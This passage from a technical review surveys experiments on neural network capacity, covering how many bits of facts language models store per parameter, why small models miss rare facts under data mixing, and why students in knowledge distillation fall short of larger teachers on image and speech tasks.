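Progressive distillation also helped on ordinary text. Panigrahi and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, on Wikipedia and books. The teacher had 12 attention heads per layer and the student had four. Early in training the teacher relied mainly on the few words around each gap, and later it used more of the context. A student that learned from a series of checkpoints predicted missing words more accurately than one that learned only from the final teacher. This shows that the student could do better than it did with the final teacher alone, but not how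 much better, because its lowest possible error is unknown.

### Sharp boundaries between sizes

Because training can fail for so many reasons, a sharp boundary between network sizes that learn a task and sizes that don't might seem to be better evidence of a capacity limit. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) tested transformers of around a million parameters and fewer. In one task, the network is given a string of correctly nested brackets and has to name the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. For ([]{()}), the answer is ({(. They varied the length of the strings and the networks' width, depth and number of attention heads, and for each length they report a "relatively sharp frontier" between the networks that could do the task and those that couldn't.

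The successes prove that networks of those sizes can represent the task, at least for strings like those in the test, but the failures show only that one training procedure didn't work. Each network trained for 6,000 steps, with the best of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Valle and Reid report averages over ten seeds, and note that the seed sometimes determined whether a network failed completely or succeeded perfectly. An average of 50 percent could mean that five seeds succeeded completely, which would prove that the network can represent the task, so the best seed is more informative here than the average.

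Training data can also make a network seem too small for a task. Valle and Reid trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 bracket pairs, all nested 16 deep. It answered correctly for 99.8 percent of new strings of that depth and essentially none of other depths. When they trained the same architecture on a mixture of depths, it answered about 94 percent correctly at depths they had randomly left out of training. So the first network's failure at other depths was not due to its size.

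AdderBoard shows how far the size limit for trained networks can move. Several contributors found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. After contributors changed the architecture, the input format and the choice of examples, trained networks with 62 and 57 parameters later passed the test without an error.

A boundary is stronger evidence of a capacity limit if a proof predicts where it falls. Sanford and colleagues' experiments on following hops through a string come closer to this. The number of layers needed matched their formula, but their proof that fewer layers can't do the task is conditional.

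## Storage experiments: how much a trained parameter holds and what is left out

A network with a few dozen parameters can add any two ten-digit numbers because addition follows a rule. Birth dates don't, so a network has to store them to reproduce them. The counting bound gives the fewest parameters that could be enough, but it doesn't show how close training comes to that minimum. Researchers have measured this by training networks on random data and calculating how many bits each parameter stores.

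### Measuring stored information

The data has to be random because a network can predict patterned data without memorising it. If there is no pattern, the network can beat chance on its training data only by memorising it.

Information theory converts the network's predictions into bits. Someone who sends an item of data to a colleague with a copy of the network needs about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives that item. The saving is the amount the network has stored:

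stored bits = (bits needed without the network) − (bits needed with it).

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, apply this to sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so it carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. If the trained network gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, encoding the sequence with the network's help takes 2 bits per token, or 128 in all, so the network has stored the other 576 bits. The researchers train copies of a network on larger and larger datasets until the total number of bits stored stops rising, and take the highest total as the network's storage capacity. This is a lower bound, since the network might store more with a better training method.

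### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used data closer to ordinary text. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun. These facts have about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person, plus a few more bits for the name. They used templates to turn the facts into short biographies, varying the wording and sentence order each time. They then trained language models on the biographies from scratch and counted only the loss on names and facts, so that learning the templates would not add to a model's measured capacity.

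GPT-2 models of 1 million to 500 million parameters were trained until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. The best models at every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth and width. When the facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned almost all of them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

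The models could also use most of what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them briefly to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. Only models right at the limit were noticeably less accurate at this than at completing the original biographies, by a factor of about 1.2.

In another version of the experiment, the larger language model Llama 2 rewrote each biography 40 times, and the smaller models were trained on the rewritten text. They still stored about 2 bits per parameter, though slightly less than before. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the drop to irrelevant details that Llama 2 added, which also took up space. The larger model's rewriting therefore didn't increase how much the smaller models could store.

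Quantisation rounds a trained model's parameters to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, and the models still stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter, so they were using at least a quarter of the 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter. One gigabyte holds either a billion 8-bit parameters, which store about 2 billion bits of facts, or two billion 4-bit parameters, which store only about 1.4 billion. A smaller model with 8-bit parameters therefore stores more facts in the same memory than a larger one with 4-bit parameters, at least with the rounding method that Allen-Zhu and Li used. Methods that train the model with low precision from the start may lose less.

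The experiments also included a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only one or two of them. With 32 experts, the model used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, but an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter, even with all the experts' parameters counted. At that rate, a mixture-of-experts model with a billion parameters that uses 88 million at a time stores about 1.5 billion bits, while an ordinary model with 88 million parameters stores about 176 million. Storage therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters and hardly at all on how many are active at once.

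*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small language models after heavy quantisation. The models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Mixture-of-experts models held up better than the others, but there were only two of them, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

### Higher and lower measurements

Morris and colleagues obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training GPT-2 models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on their random sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored nothing.

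Their paper also tests models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but on a different task, telling whether a given text was in the training data. This becomes harder as the data outgrows the model's storage capacity. For three sizes of dataset, their formula predicted that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This is indirect evidence that storage keeps growing roughly in proportion to model size well beyond 20 million parameters.

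*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits of storage for each additional parameter. The networks had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned random labels for random strings of four tokens.

Song and Ye's training procedure discourages memorisation by shrinking every weight by 0.1 percent at each step and randomly switching off a fifth of the signals in the feedforward layers. They use both settings in their main experiment, on arithmetic, and kept them in the storage measurement to find out how much a network could memorise under the same conditions. In the storage measurement, training also stops early if the loss hasn't improved for 100 passes. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the most such networks could store.

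The gap between 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences and 2 for biographies is harder to explain. The amount of training may be one reason. The largest network in Morris and colleagues' table, with 6.86 million parameters, stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Their training runs were long enough to go through a dataset of that size about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. But another experiment, described below, used up to 40,000 exposures and still found only about 2.2 bits per parameter. The biography models also had to learn to read varied sentences, which takes parameters. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

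Measured capacity can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage in adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a trained model and train separately. The best result was 2.00 bits per parameter. One smaller model scored exactly zero on the largest dataset, even though training had shortened the code for a random sequence from 1,068 bits to about 840. The rule counted only savings below the 704 bits that the sequence would need without any model. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), networks of the same size stored 2 to 8 times as many facts under a simple test of training accuracy as under a stricter criterion.

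These measurements give different sizes for a network that stores the table of ten million random facts. Each fact has 1,000 possible answers, so the table contains 99.7 million bits.

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound for 16-bit parameters | 16 | 6.2 million |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 27.7 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 49.8 million |
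| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 99.7 million |
| Random labels, with training that discourages memorisation | 0.785 | 127 million |
| Biographies, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 142 million |

The fifth row is a long extrapolation, since Song and Ye's largest network in this experiment had about 21,000 parameters. For a model that has to get nearly every fact right, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1.8 bits per parameter is safer than 2 and gives an estimate of 55 million parameters.

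A network of 20 million 16-bit parameters has 320 million bits, more than three times as many as the table needs, but training would still fail to store the whole table at any of the measured rates. That failure would not prove that the network is too small. The counting bound proves a network too small only below 6.2 million parameters, and then for nearly all such tables.

### Memorising or finding the rule

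Song and Ye measured storage to explain when a network memorises its examples and when it learns a rule. Their task was division modulo a prime p. The network trains on half of all the problems and has to solve the other half. Large networks often grok this task, meaning that they memorise the training problems first and learn to solve new ones only much later.

A network can be large enough to memorise the training problems and still learn the rule without this delay. For p = 113 there are 6,328 training problems, and at 6.85 bits per answer they contain about 43,300 bits. Memorising them at 0.785 bits per parameter takes about 55,000 parameters, but networks somewhat larger than this showed no delay.

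Song and Ye explain the delay as a race between memorising and finding the rule. They measured how long each network took to memorise random data with the same number of bits. The time depended almost entirely on the fraction f of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill:

passes through the data ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1f).

A network takes about 3,100 passes to memorise data that would fill half its capacity, and about 37 to memorise data that would fill a tenth. The time needed to learn the rule also falls as networks get larger, but less steeply. Small networks therefore learn the rule before they have memorised the examples, while larger networks memorise the examples first.

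Across ten primes, the size at which networks began to grok consistently correlated closely with the size at which the two times were equal (rank correlation 0.988). The actual size was typically about 32 percent smaller than predicted. This error changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each new setting.

For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved almost all of the new problems had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to memorise the training problems. These networks apparently encoded the data more compactly than a list of answers would. Even smaller networks failed within 5,000 passes, but that doesn't show that they were too small to represent division. A network can therefore be too small to memorise its training examples, at least with a given training method, and still be large enough for the task.

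### A width that grows with the logarithm

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported a result that seems to contradict all these linear estimates. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object", with three facts about each subject, and searched for the smallest width at which a network learned every fact. For N facts, the width they needed was approximately

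d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

The average width rose only from 3.3 to 19 as the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920. Once the number of facts is large, doubling it adds only about two to the width. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law but not this formula.

The networks' attention and feedforward layers stayed very small, with 4,617 parameters at 49,920 facts. Each answer was one of 16,640 possible objects, so the facts contained 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. Storing them all in these layers would require about 152 bits per parameter. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the layers could hold only about 148,000 bits, so by the counting bound most of the facts must be stored elsewhere.

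They are in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of d numbers at the start of the network. Every subject in these experiments was a single token with its own row in the table, and training adjusted the rows along with the other parameters. More facts therefore meant more subjects and more rows. Basareh and colleagues give the breakdown themselves:

| Facts | Width | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits of facts | Bits per parameter, counting all |
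|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 176 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 6,257 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,856 | 68,780 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 700,000 | 2.18 |

At the largest size, the embedding table holds 99 percent of the parameters. Counting all parameters, storage levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure and far below the 16 or 32 bits that the counting bound allows. The logarithmic and linear estimates are compatible. Each new subject adds one row of d numbers to the table and three facts of log₂ n bits each, where n is the number of subjects. When the table holds most of the parameters, the network therefore stores about 3 log₂ n / d bits per parameter. This ratio changes little because both log₂ n and d grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts.

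Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that such a network can work. In their construction, a subject's row holds the answers for all of its relations together, and the feedforward layer selects the answer for the queried relation. This layer needs a width proportional to R log N, where N is now the number of subjects and R the number of relations. They also found evidence of this mechanism in trained networks. When they replaced the subjects' rows with rows for a new set of facts and left the feedforward layer unchanged, the network answered questions about the new facts without further training.

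Their lower bound, for questions that combine at least two facts in a single pass, can be written as

W + (N + R)D ≥ (R − 1)N log₂(N/e),

where W is the number of bits in the attention and feedforward layers and D is the number of bits in one token's row. The left side is the total number of bits in the network, so this is the counting bound with the embedding table included. A network can move facts from its layers into its table, but the total must still grow at least in proportion to N log N.

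Keeping facts in the table saves computation, since the network looks up only the rows it needs, but it doesn't save memory. Most language models also have a fixed vocabulary and split a person's name into several tokens, so they can't add a row for every new person. Basareh and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the logarithmic law holds with a table of fixed size.

One of their experiments suggests it would not. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of subjects. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the table was tiny and the network needed a width of 45. But the total parameter count comes to about 55,800 in the first case and 33,600 in the second, or 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter.

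Depth gives a similar result. At a width of 8, a one-layer network could learn 730 facts and a sixteen-layer network 4,850, about 6.6 times as many. But the total number of parameters also grew less than sixteenfold, because adding layers doesn't enlarge the table. Counting all parameters, including the table, the one-layer network stored about 2.0 bits per parameter and the sixteen-layer network about 1.9.

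Careful tuning greatly reduced the width needed. Basareh and colleagues ran at least 120 trials for each dataset size, varying the learning rate, schedule and weight decay, and let the networks see each fact up to 40,000 times. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width needed grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of as a logarithm. When a network failed under limited tuning but succeeded after a fuller search, the cause of the failure was its training rather than its size.

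Tuning also determined whether networks used patterns in the facts. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric, so "A is a sibling of B" came with "B is a sibling of A". In another, a third of the facts followed from the other two thirds. These datasets contain less information than random ones of the same size, and fully tuned networks learned them at a smaller width, but networks with limited tuning needed the same width as for random facts.

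### What a full model leaves out

A language model's training data usually contains far more information than the model can store. Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until the models had no capacity left. With still larger datasets, they memorised less about particular passages and became better at predicting new text.

Which facts a full model keeps depends on how much each one reduces the training loss. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to packing a knapsack with a weight limit. If the goods can be divided freely, the best strategy is to start with whatever has the highest value per kilogram. For a language model, the weight is the number of bits and the value is the reduction in average loss.

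Suppose that a fraction r of the training data consists of random facts and the rest is web text. If each fact makes up a fraction p of the fact data, storing one more bit of a fact reduces the average loss by rp. This marginal value is the same for the first bit and the last. The marginal value of web text falls as the model learns more of it, because the most useful patterns come first. If the loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α) for a model that devotes M bits to it, one more bit reduces the average loss by

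(1 − r) · Aα · M^(−α−1).

An ideal learner therefore spends all its capacity on web text until this value has fallen to rp. That happens at

M* = [(1 − r)Aα / (rp)]^(1/(α+1)).

From this point on, every additional bit of capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all. Suppose M* is 100 million bits and the facts contain 10 million. A model with a capacity of 100 million bits then stores none of the facts, a model with 105 million stores half, and a model with 110 million stores all of them. The first model has ten times the capacity needed to hold the facts, but storing them would increase its average loss.

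The same reasoning gives a critical mixing ratio, the fraction of fact data below which a model of a given size learns none of the facts. For small ratios, this threshold is proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Their 70-million-parameter models saw 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 25 percent of the data or less, these models recalled almost none of the facts, and accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 percent. For 410-million-parameter models trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy stayed near zero until biographies exceeded 30 percent of the data, and it reached 80 percent when they made up 40 percent. Accuracy jumped in a similar way when model size increased and the share of biographies stayed fixed.

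Longer training helped little. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as before, with biographies making up 20 percent of the data. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and the model's accuracy was still near zero. Yet in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures were enough for a model trained only on biographies to reach its storage capacity.

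The model had more than enough capacity for the biographies alone. If each contains about 47.6 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits, while 70 million parameters can store about 140 million at 2 bits each. The same architecture learned many of the biographies when they made up a larger share of the data. If the theory is right, the model did not learn them at the smaller share because other uses of its parameters reduced the training loss more, much as the linear classifier with the lowest loss on XOR was not the most accurate one.

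The theory describes an ideal learner with unlimited training, though, so slow learning might explain part of the result. As Gu and colleagues lowered the share of biographies in the training data, the number of steps needed to reach 40 percent accuracy at first rose in inverse proportion to that share, then much faster. At a 25 percent share, training took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares. The experiments can't show whether a model just below the threshold would never learn the facts or would learn them but take impractically long.

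An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that other data can interfere without taking up much space. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, most of whom a model saw at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, models stored 20 times less useful information than without the extra text, although they had learned almost nothing about the other people. The gap shrank to a factor of 3 with 300 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000, so the extra text mainly slowed learning in this experiment. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the gap at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2.

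### Why rare subjects can disappear

Gu and colleagues' theory also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). They tested this with 10,000 biographies, divided into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.152, compared with the 1.283 predicted from how the loss on web text fell with model size. At the measured exponent, a fact has to appear about 14 times as often for a model a tenth as large to learn it.

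A small model can therefore write well and solve common problems but store no facts about a rare subject. Learning grammar and common patterns improves its predictions in almost every sentence, while learning a fact about an obscure composer helps only in the few documents that mention it. If all the facts about a subject are about equally rare, they fall below the threshold together, and the model learns none of them. Real subjects usually include both common and rare facts, so the change is probably more gradual than with invented biographies. Gu and colleagues found a similar relation in released models between size and the popularity of the facts they have learned, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual knowledge to estimate how many parameters a model has.

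The effect also appears when models learn a procedure. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical text and replaced the documents mentioning "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Models again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as they got larger or as the share of mathematical text rose. A small model may therefore lack a simple procedure only because the procedure was rare in its training data.

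This also means that a model can learn more facts from a dataset that contains fewer of them. If a developer discards half the biographies and keeps the total amount of biographical text the same, each remaining biography appears twice as often, which may lift it above the threshold. Gu and colleagues tried this with 410-million-parameter models that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies, the models' accuracy over the full set was 23.5 percent, close to the maximum of 25. Accuracy rose to 39.8 percent when they kept 56 percent of the biographies, but fell to nearly zero when they kept 62.5 percent.

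Rephrasing the facts more briefly has the same effect without discarding any, because more copies fit into the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues took real biographies from Wikipedia and added a short formula to each, giving the person's name, birth date and occupation. They kept the total share of biographical text at 10 percent. When the formulas amounted to a tenth as many tokens as the original biographies, the models learned 4 times as many facts, and at three tenths they learned 20 times as many. The models' performance on general benchmarks changed by no more than 2 percentage points. A teacher model could write such summaries, so distillation can change which facts a small student learns without giving it more room to store them.

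*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the training facts contain more information than a model can store, the model gets fewer facts right than its capacity would allow. The problem is worse when some facts are much more common than others. The paper's method limits the number of facts and evens out their frequencies, using the training loss to decide which facts to remove. On a Wikipedia dataset, a model of 110 million parameters trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, and as many as a model of 1.3 billion parameters learned from the full dataset. With standard training, the larger model therefore learned only about 30 percent more facts than the smaller one, despite having more than ten times as many parameters, so it was probably well below its capacity.

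## Teacher and student experiments on image classification

Researchers have had to judge whether an image classifier is too small by comparing it with other networks, and the debate about capacity and distillation began with these comparisons. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to tell cats from dogs in photographs, so researchers can't calculate the network size needed as they can for a table of random facts, which contains a known number of bits.

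### Shallow students of deep teachers

In the early 2010s deep networks were better than shallow ones at recognising speech and images, but it was unclear whether the tasks required depth or depth only made training easier. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this by training networks with one hidden layer (the students) to imitate deep ones (the teachers). Training minimised the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

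Their clearest result comes from TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the network has to identify individual sounds. Some networks have a convolutional layer, which applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position of the input.

| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
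| One hidden layer | 12 million | Teacher's scores | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | Teacher's scores | 20.0% |
| One convolutional and three hidden layers | 13 million | Labels | 19.5% |
| Teacher: nine convolutional networks | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |

With a teacher, the small shallow network did slightly better than a three-layer network of the same size. The shallow network trained on labels could have represented the function learned from the teacher, so its 23.1 percent error was at least 1.5 points above the lowest error it could have reached. The students never matched their teacher's accuracy, but they kept improving with better teachers. Ba and Caruana took this as a sign that the students had not yet reached the limit of their capacity.

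Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are less convincing. Networks without convolution did badly on it at any depth, so they gave the student one convolutional layer. The student had about 70 million parameters and an error rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for its teacher, a group of four networks. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, put the teacher's size at only 8.6 million parameters.

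Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better teacher and limits on the students' size. The teacher averaged the scores of 16 convolutional networks with 83.4 million parameters in total, and it classified 93.8 percent of the test images correctly. For each type and size of student, an automatic search tuned the layer widths and the training settings. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

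| Student | 1 million parameters | 3.16 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
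| Four convolutional layers | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Distillation helped the shallowest convolutional students most. At 10 million parameters, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points for students with one convolutional layer and by less than one point for those with four. But it didn't close the gap between architectures. A student with two convolutional layers and a million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million.

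Urban and colleagues conclude that accurate networks of this size need several convolutional layers, but they acknowledge that they might not have trained the shallow networks well enough.

Part of the difficulty is that copying a convolutional layer without using convolution takes far more weights. The first layer of their best single network applies 76 filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which takes 2,052 weights. A layer without convolution that copied it would need a separate weight for each pairing of the 3,072 input numbers with the 77,824 outputs, or about 239 million. Students with 31.6 million parameters were too small for such a copy, though they might have represented some other good solution. The training data may also have been inadequate, because a network without convolution has to learn to recognise a wing on the left of the picture separately from a wing on the right,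 and the images may not show enough wings in enough places.

### Larger teachers and worse students

Cho and Hariharan varied the teacher while keeping the student fixed. They used residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. One student had 16 layers and 0.17 million parameters. Its teachers had the same depth but were up to eight times as wide. The table gives average error rates on CIFAR-10 over five runs and the percentage of images on which student and teacher gave different answers.

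| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's error | Student's error | Disagreement, training images | Disagreement, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 8.75 | – | – |
| 0.69 million | 6.27 | 7.61 | – | – |
| 1.55 million | 5.34 | 7.68 | 1.70 | 6.32 |
| 2.74 million | 4.96 | 7.73 | 1.69 | 6.52 |
| 6.17 million | 4.53 | 7.93 | 1.94 | 6.91 |
| 10.96 million | 4.41 | 8.03 | 1.69 | 7.01 |

Every teacher helped, but once teachers had more than 0.69 million parameters, the student got worse as the teacher improved. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, distillation raised the error rate of a ResNet-18 (the number is how many layers it has) from 30.24 percent with labels alone to 30.79 percent with a ResNet-34 as its teacher and 30.95 percent with a ResNet-50.

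Cho and Hariharan considered two explanations. Either the student could imitate the large teacher but gained nothing from doing so, or it couldn't imitate the teacher. They chose the second because the student disagreed more with larger teachers, and inferred that the student had too little capacity to represent a solution close to the teacher's.

Their own measurements don't support that last step well. A student that lacks the capacity to represent its teacher should have trouble matching it even on the training images, where training directly reduces the difference between them. But on those images the student disagreed with the 1.55-million-parameter teacher 1.70 percent of the time and with the largest teacher 1.69 percent of the time. Disagreement rose steadily with teacher size only on new images, which suggests that the student learned the teacher's answers without learning how the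 teacher generalises. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because both networks classify almost all training images correctly, and they can give the same answer while assigning different probabilities.

The ImageNet results have a similar problem. At the end of training, the distillation loss on the training images was 1.36 with the ResNet-34 teacher and 1.55 with the ResNet-50, but 2.92 with a ResNet-18 teacher, which the student could have copied exactly. Losses for different teachers aren't strictly comparable, because cross-entropy includes the teacher's own entropy. Still, the loss was highest in the only case where the student's capacity could not have been the cause.

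Cho and Hariharan's remedy was to stop training the teacher early. When they cut the largest teacher's training from 200 passes through the data to 65, the teacher's error rose from 4.41 to 5.27 percent, but the student's fell from 8.03 to 7.48 percent, lower than with any fully trained teacher. They suggest that a large network trained briefly behaves like a smaller one, so the student can match it. That may be true, but the student's architecture can evidently reach an error of about 7.5 percent, so even if it could not represent the large teacher exactly, that limit did not force its error up to 8 percent. A half-trained teacher can also help a student that has ample capacity, as progressive distillation did with sparse parity.

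On ImageNet they also stopped the distillation partway and finished the student's training on the true labels alone. With this change, every teacher improved the student, whose error was between 29.0 and 29.5 percent. The smallest teacher still produced the best student.

Another of their experiments added attention transfer, in which the student also learns to match where in the image the teacher's layers respond most strongly. Without it, the error of a student with 0.36 million parameters rose from 6.95 to 7.23 percent as its teacher grew from 3.3 to 23 million parameters. With attention transfer, the error was 6.53 percent with the smaller teacher and 6.49 percent with the larger one. The 0.17-million-parameter student still did worse with a larger teacher, but attention transfer made the difference smaller.

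Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation*, attribute the capacity gap to confidence. Large networks tend to produce larger scores and therefore more extreme probabilities, which a small student has trouble matching and doesn't need to match. Cho and Hariharan had tried a temperature of 20 without removing the decline. But a temperature divides the teacher's and the student's scores by the same number, so the teacher's scores stay just as large relative to the student's, and the student still has to match them. Guo and colleagues rescale both sets of scores to the same overall length. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this raised one student's accuracy from 75.5 to 77.7 percent. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 as its teacher reached 73.0 percent accuracy.

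### Teacher assistants

Another approach puts a network of intermediate size, called a teacher assistant, between teacher and student. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) distil the teacher into the assistant and then the assistant into the student. They argue that a larger teacher is more accurate but also harder to imitate and more confident, and that an assistant reduces both disadvantages.

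The table gives accuracies in percent. The plain convolutional student had two convolutional layers, its assistant four and its teacher ten. The ResNet student, assistant and teacher had 8, 20 and 110 layers on the CIFAR datasets, and 14, 20 and 50 on ImageNet.

| Training | Plain student, CIFAR-10 | Plain student, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
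| Labels only | 70.16 | 41.09 | 88.52 | 61.37 | 65.20 |
| Direct distillation | 72.57 | 44.57 | 88.65 | 61.41 | 66.60 |
| With assistant | 73.51 | 44.92 | 88.98 | 61.82 | 67.36 |

Distilling through an assistant did at least as well as direct distillation for every assistant size tested except one. The exception was an eight-layer assistant, with which the plain student reached 44.28 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best assistant was usually the one whose accuracy was about halfway between the student's and the teacher's, even if its number of layers was not. For the smallest plain student, a chain through every intermediate size worked best. Each figure is the best test accuracy from 120 tuning trials, so all of them are somewhat too high. Some of the gains are also small. The ResNet's 0.33-point gain on CIFAR-10 is 33 of 10,000 test images, about one standard error.

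Mirzadeh and colleagues support the method by extending the error bounds of Lopez-Paz and colleagues. They assume that the approximation errors from teacher to assistant and from assistant to student add up to no more than the error from teacher to student directly. As in the original bounds, the two sides are equal if each error is the smallest possible, so any advantage must come from easier learning at each step.

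Cho and Hariharan had tried the same idea without success. They distilled their largest CIFAR-10 teacher into a medium network, then distilled that network into the 0.17-million-parameter student. The student's average error was 7.99 percent, compared with 8.03 percent when it learned directly from the large teacher and 7.68 percent when it learned from a medium network trained only on labels. Learning from the large teacher made the medium network more accurate but a worse teacher. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the opposite for their plain networks, where distilled assistants taught better than assistants trained from scratch.

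The two groups also disagree about stopping the teacher's training early. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a six-layer teacher for 5, 10, 15 or 100 passes, and the student did better the longer they trained the teacher. But they tested nothing between 15 and 100 passes, and Cho and Hariharan got their best results from teachers trained for 65. The studies also used different networks, and only Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the temperature and the weight of the teacher's signal separately for each experiment. The results don't show which of these differences matters.

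### Students with the teacher's architecture

Stanton and colleagues trained a small ResNet student with the same architecture as its teacher. After 5,000 passes over the training data, the student still matched the teacher's predictions on only 83 percent of the training images, so a lack of capacity could not have caused the mismatch.

They first checked that distillation can work as intended. They trained LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, on only 200 images, to about 85 percent accuracy. A student with the same architecture then learned from this teacher's answers on up to several hundred thousand images of handwritten characters, and agreed with it on more than 99 percent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on less than 80 percent of test images, even when distillation used 50,000 additional synthetic images.

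Stanton and colleagues tested whether the students had seen too little of the teacher's behaviour by distilling a group of five ResNets into one with rotated, recoloured, blended and synthetic images. Blending pairs of images worked best, but it raised agreement between student and teacher on test images only from 84.5 to 86 percent. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much, because all the networks were right about many of the same images. In another test, the teachers learned from half of the dataset and the students from the other half. This improved agreement slightly but lowered the students' accuracy.

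More varied images also made training harder. For a student with the same architecture as its teacher, agreement with the teacher on the training set fell to 95 percent with the synthetic images and to 60 percent with the strongest distortions. So a student needs many different examples to identify the teacher's function, but training fits them less closely as more are added.

Stanton and colleagues therefore concentrated on optimisation. Replacing the usual training algorithm with Adam reduced the student's agreement with the teacher. Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher barely changed agreement, which was 77.1 percent compared with 77.2 percent for other random weights. Unless the student started fairly close to the teacher's final weights, training settled in a different region of parameter space with a higher loss.

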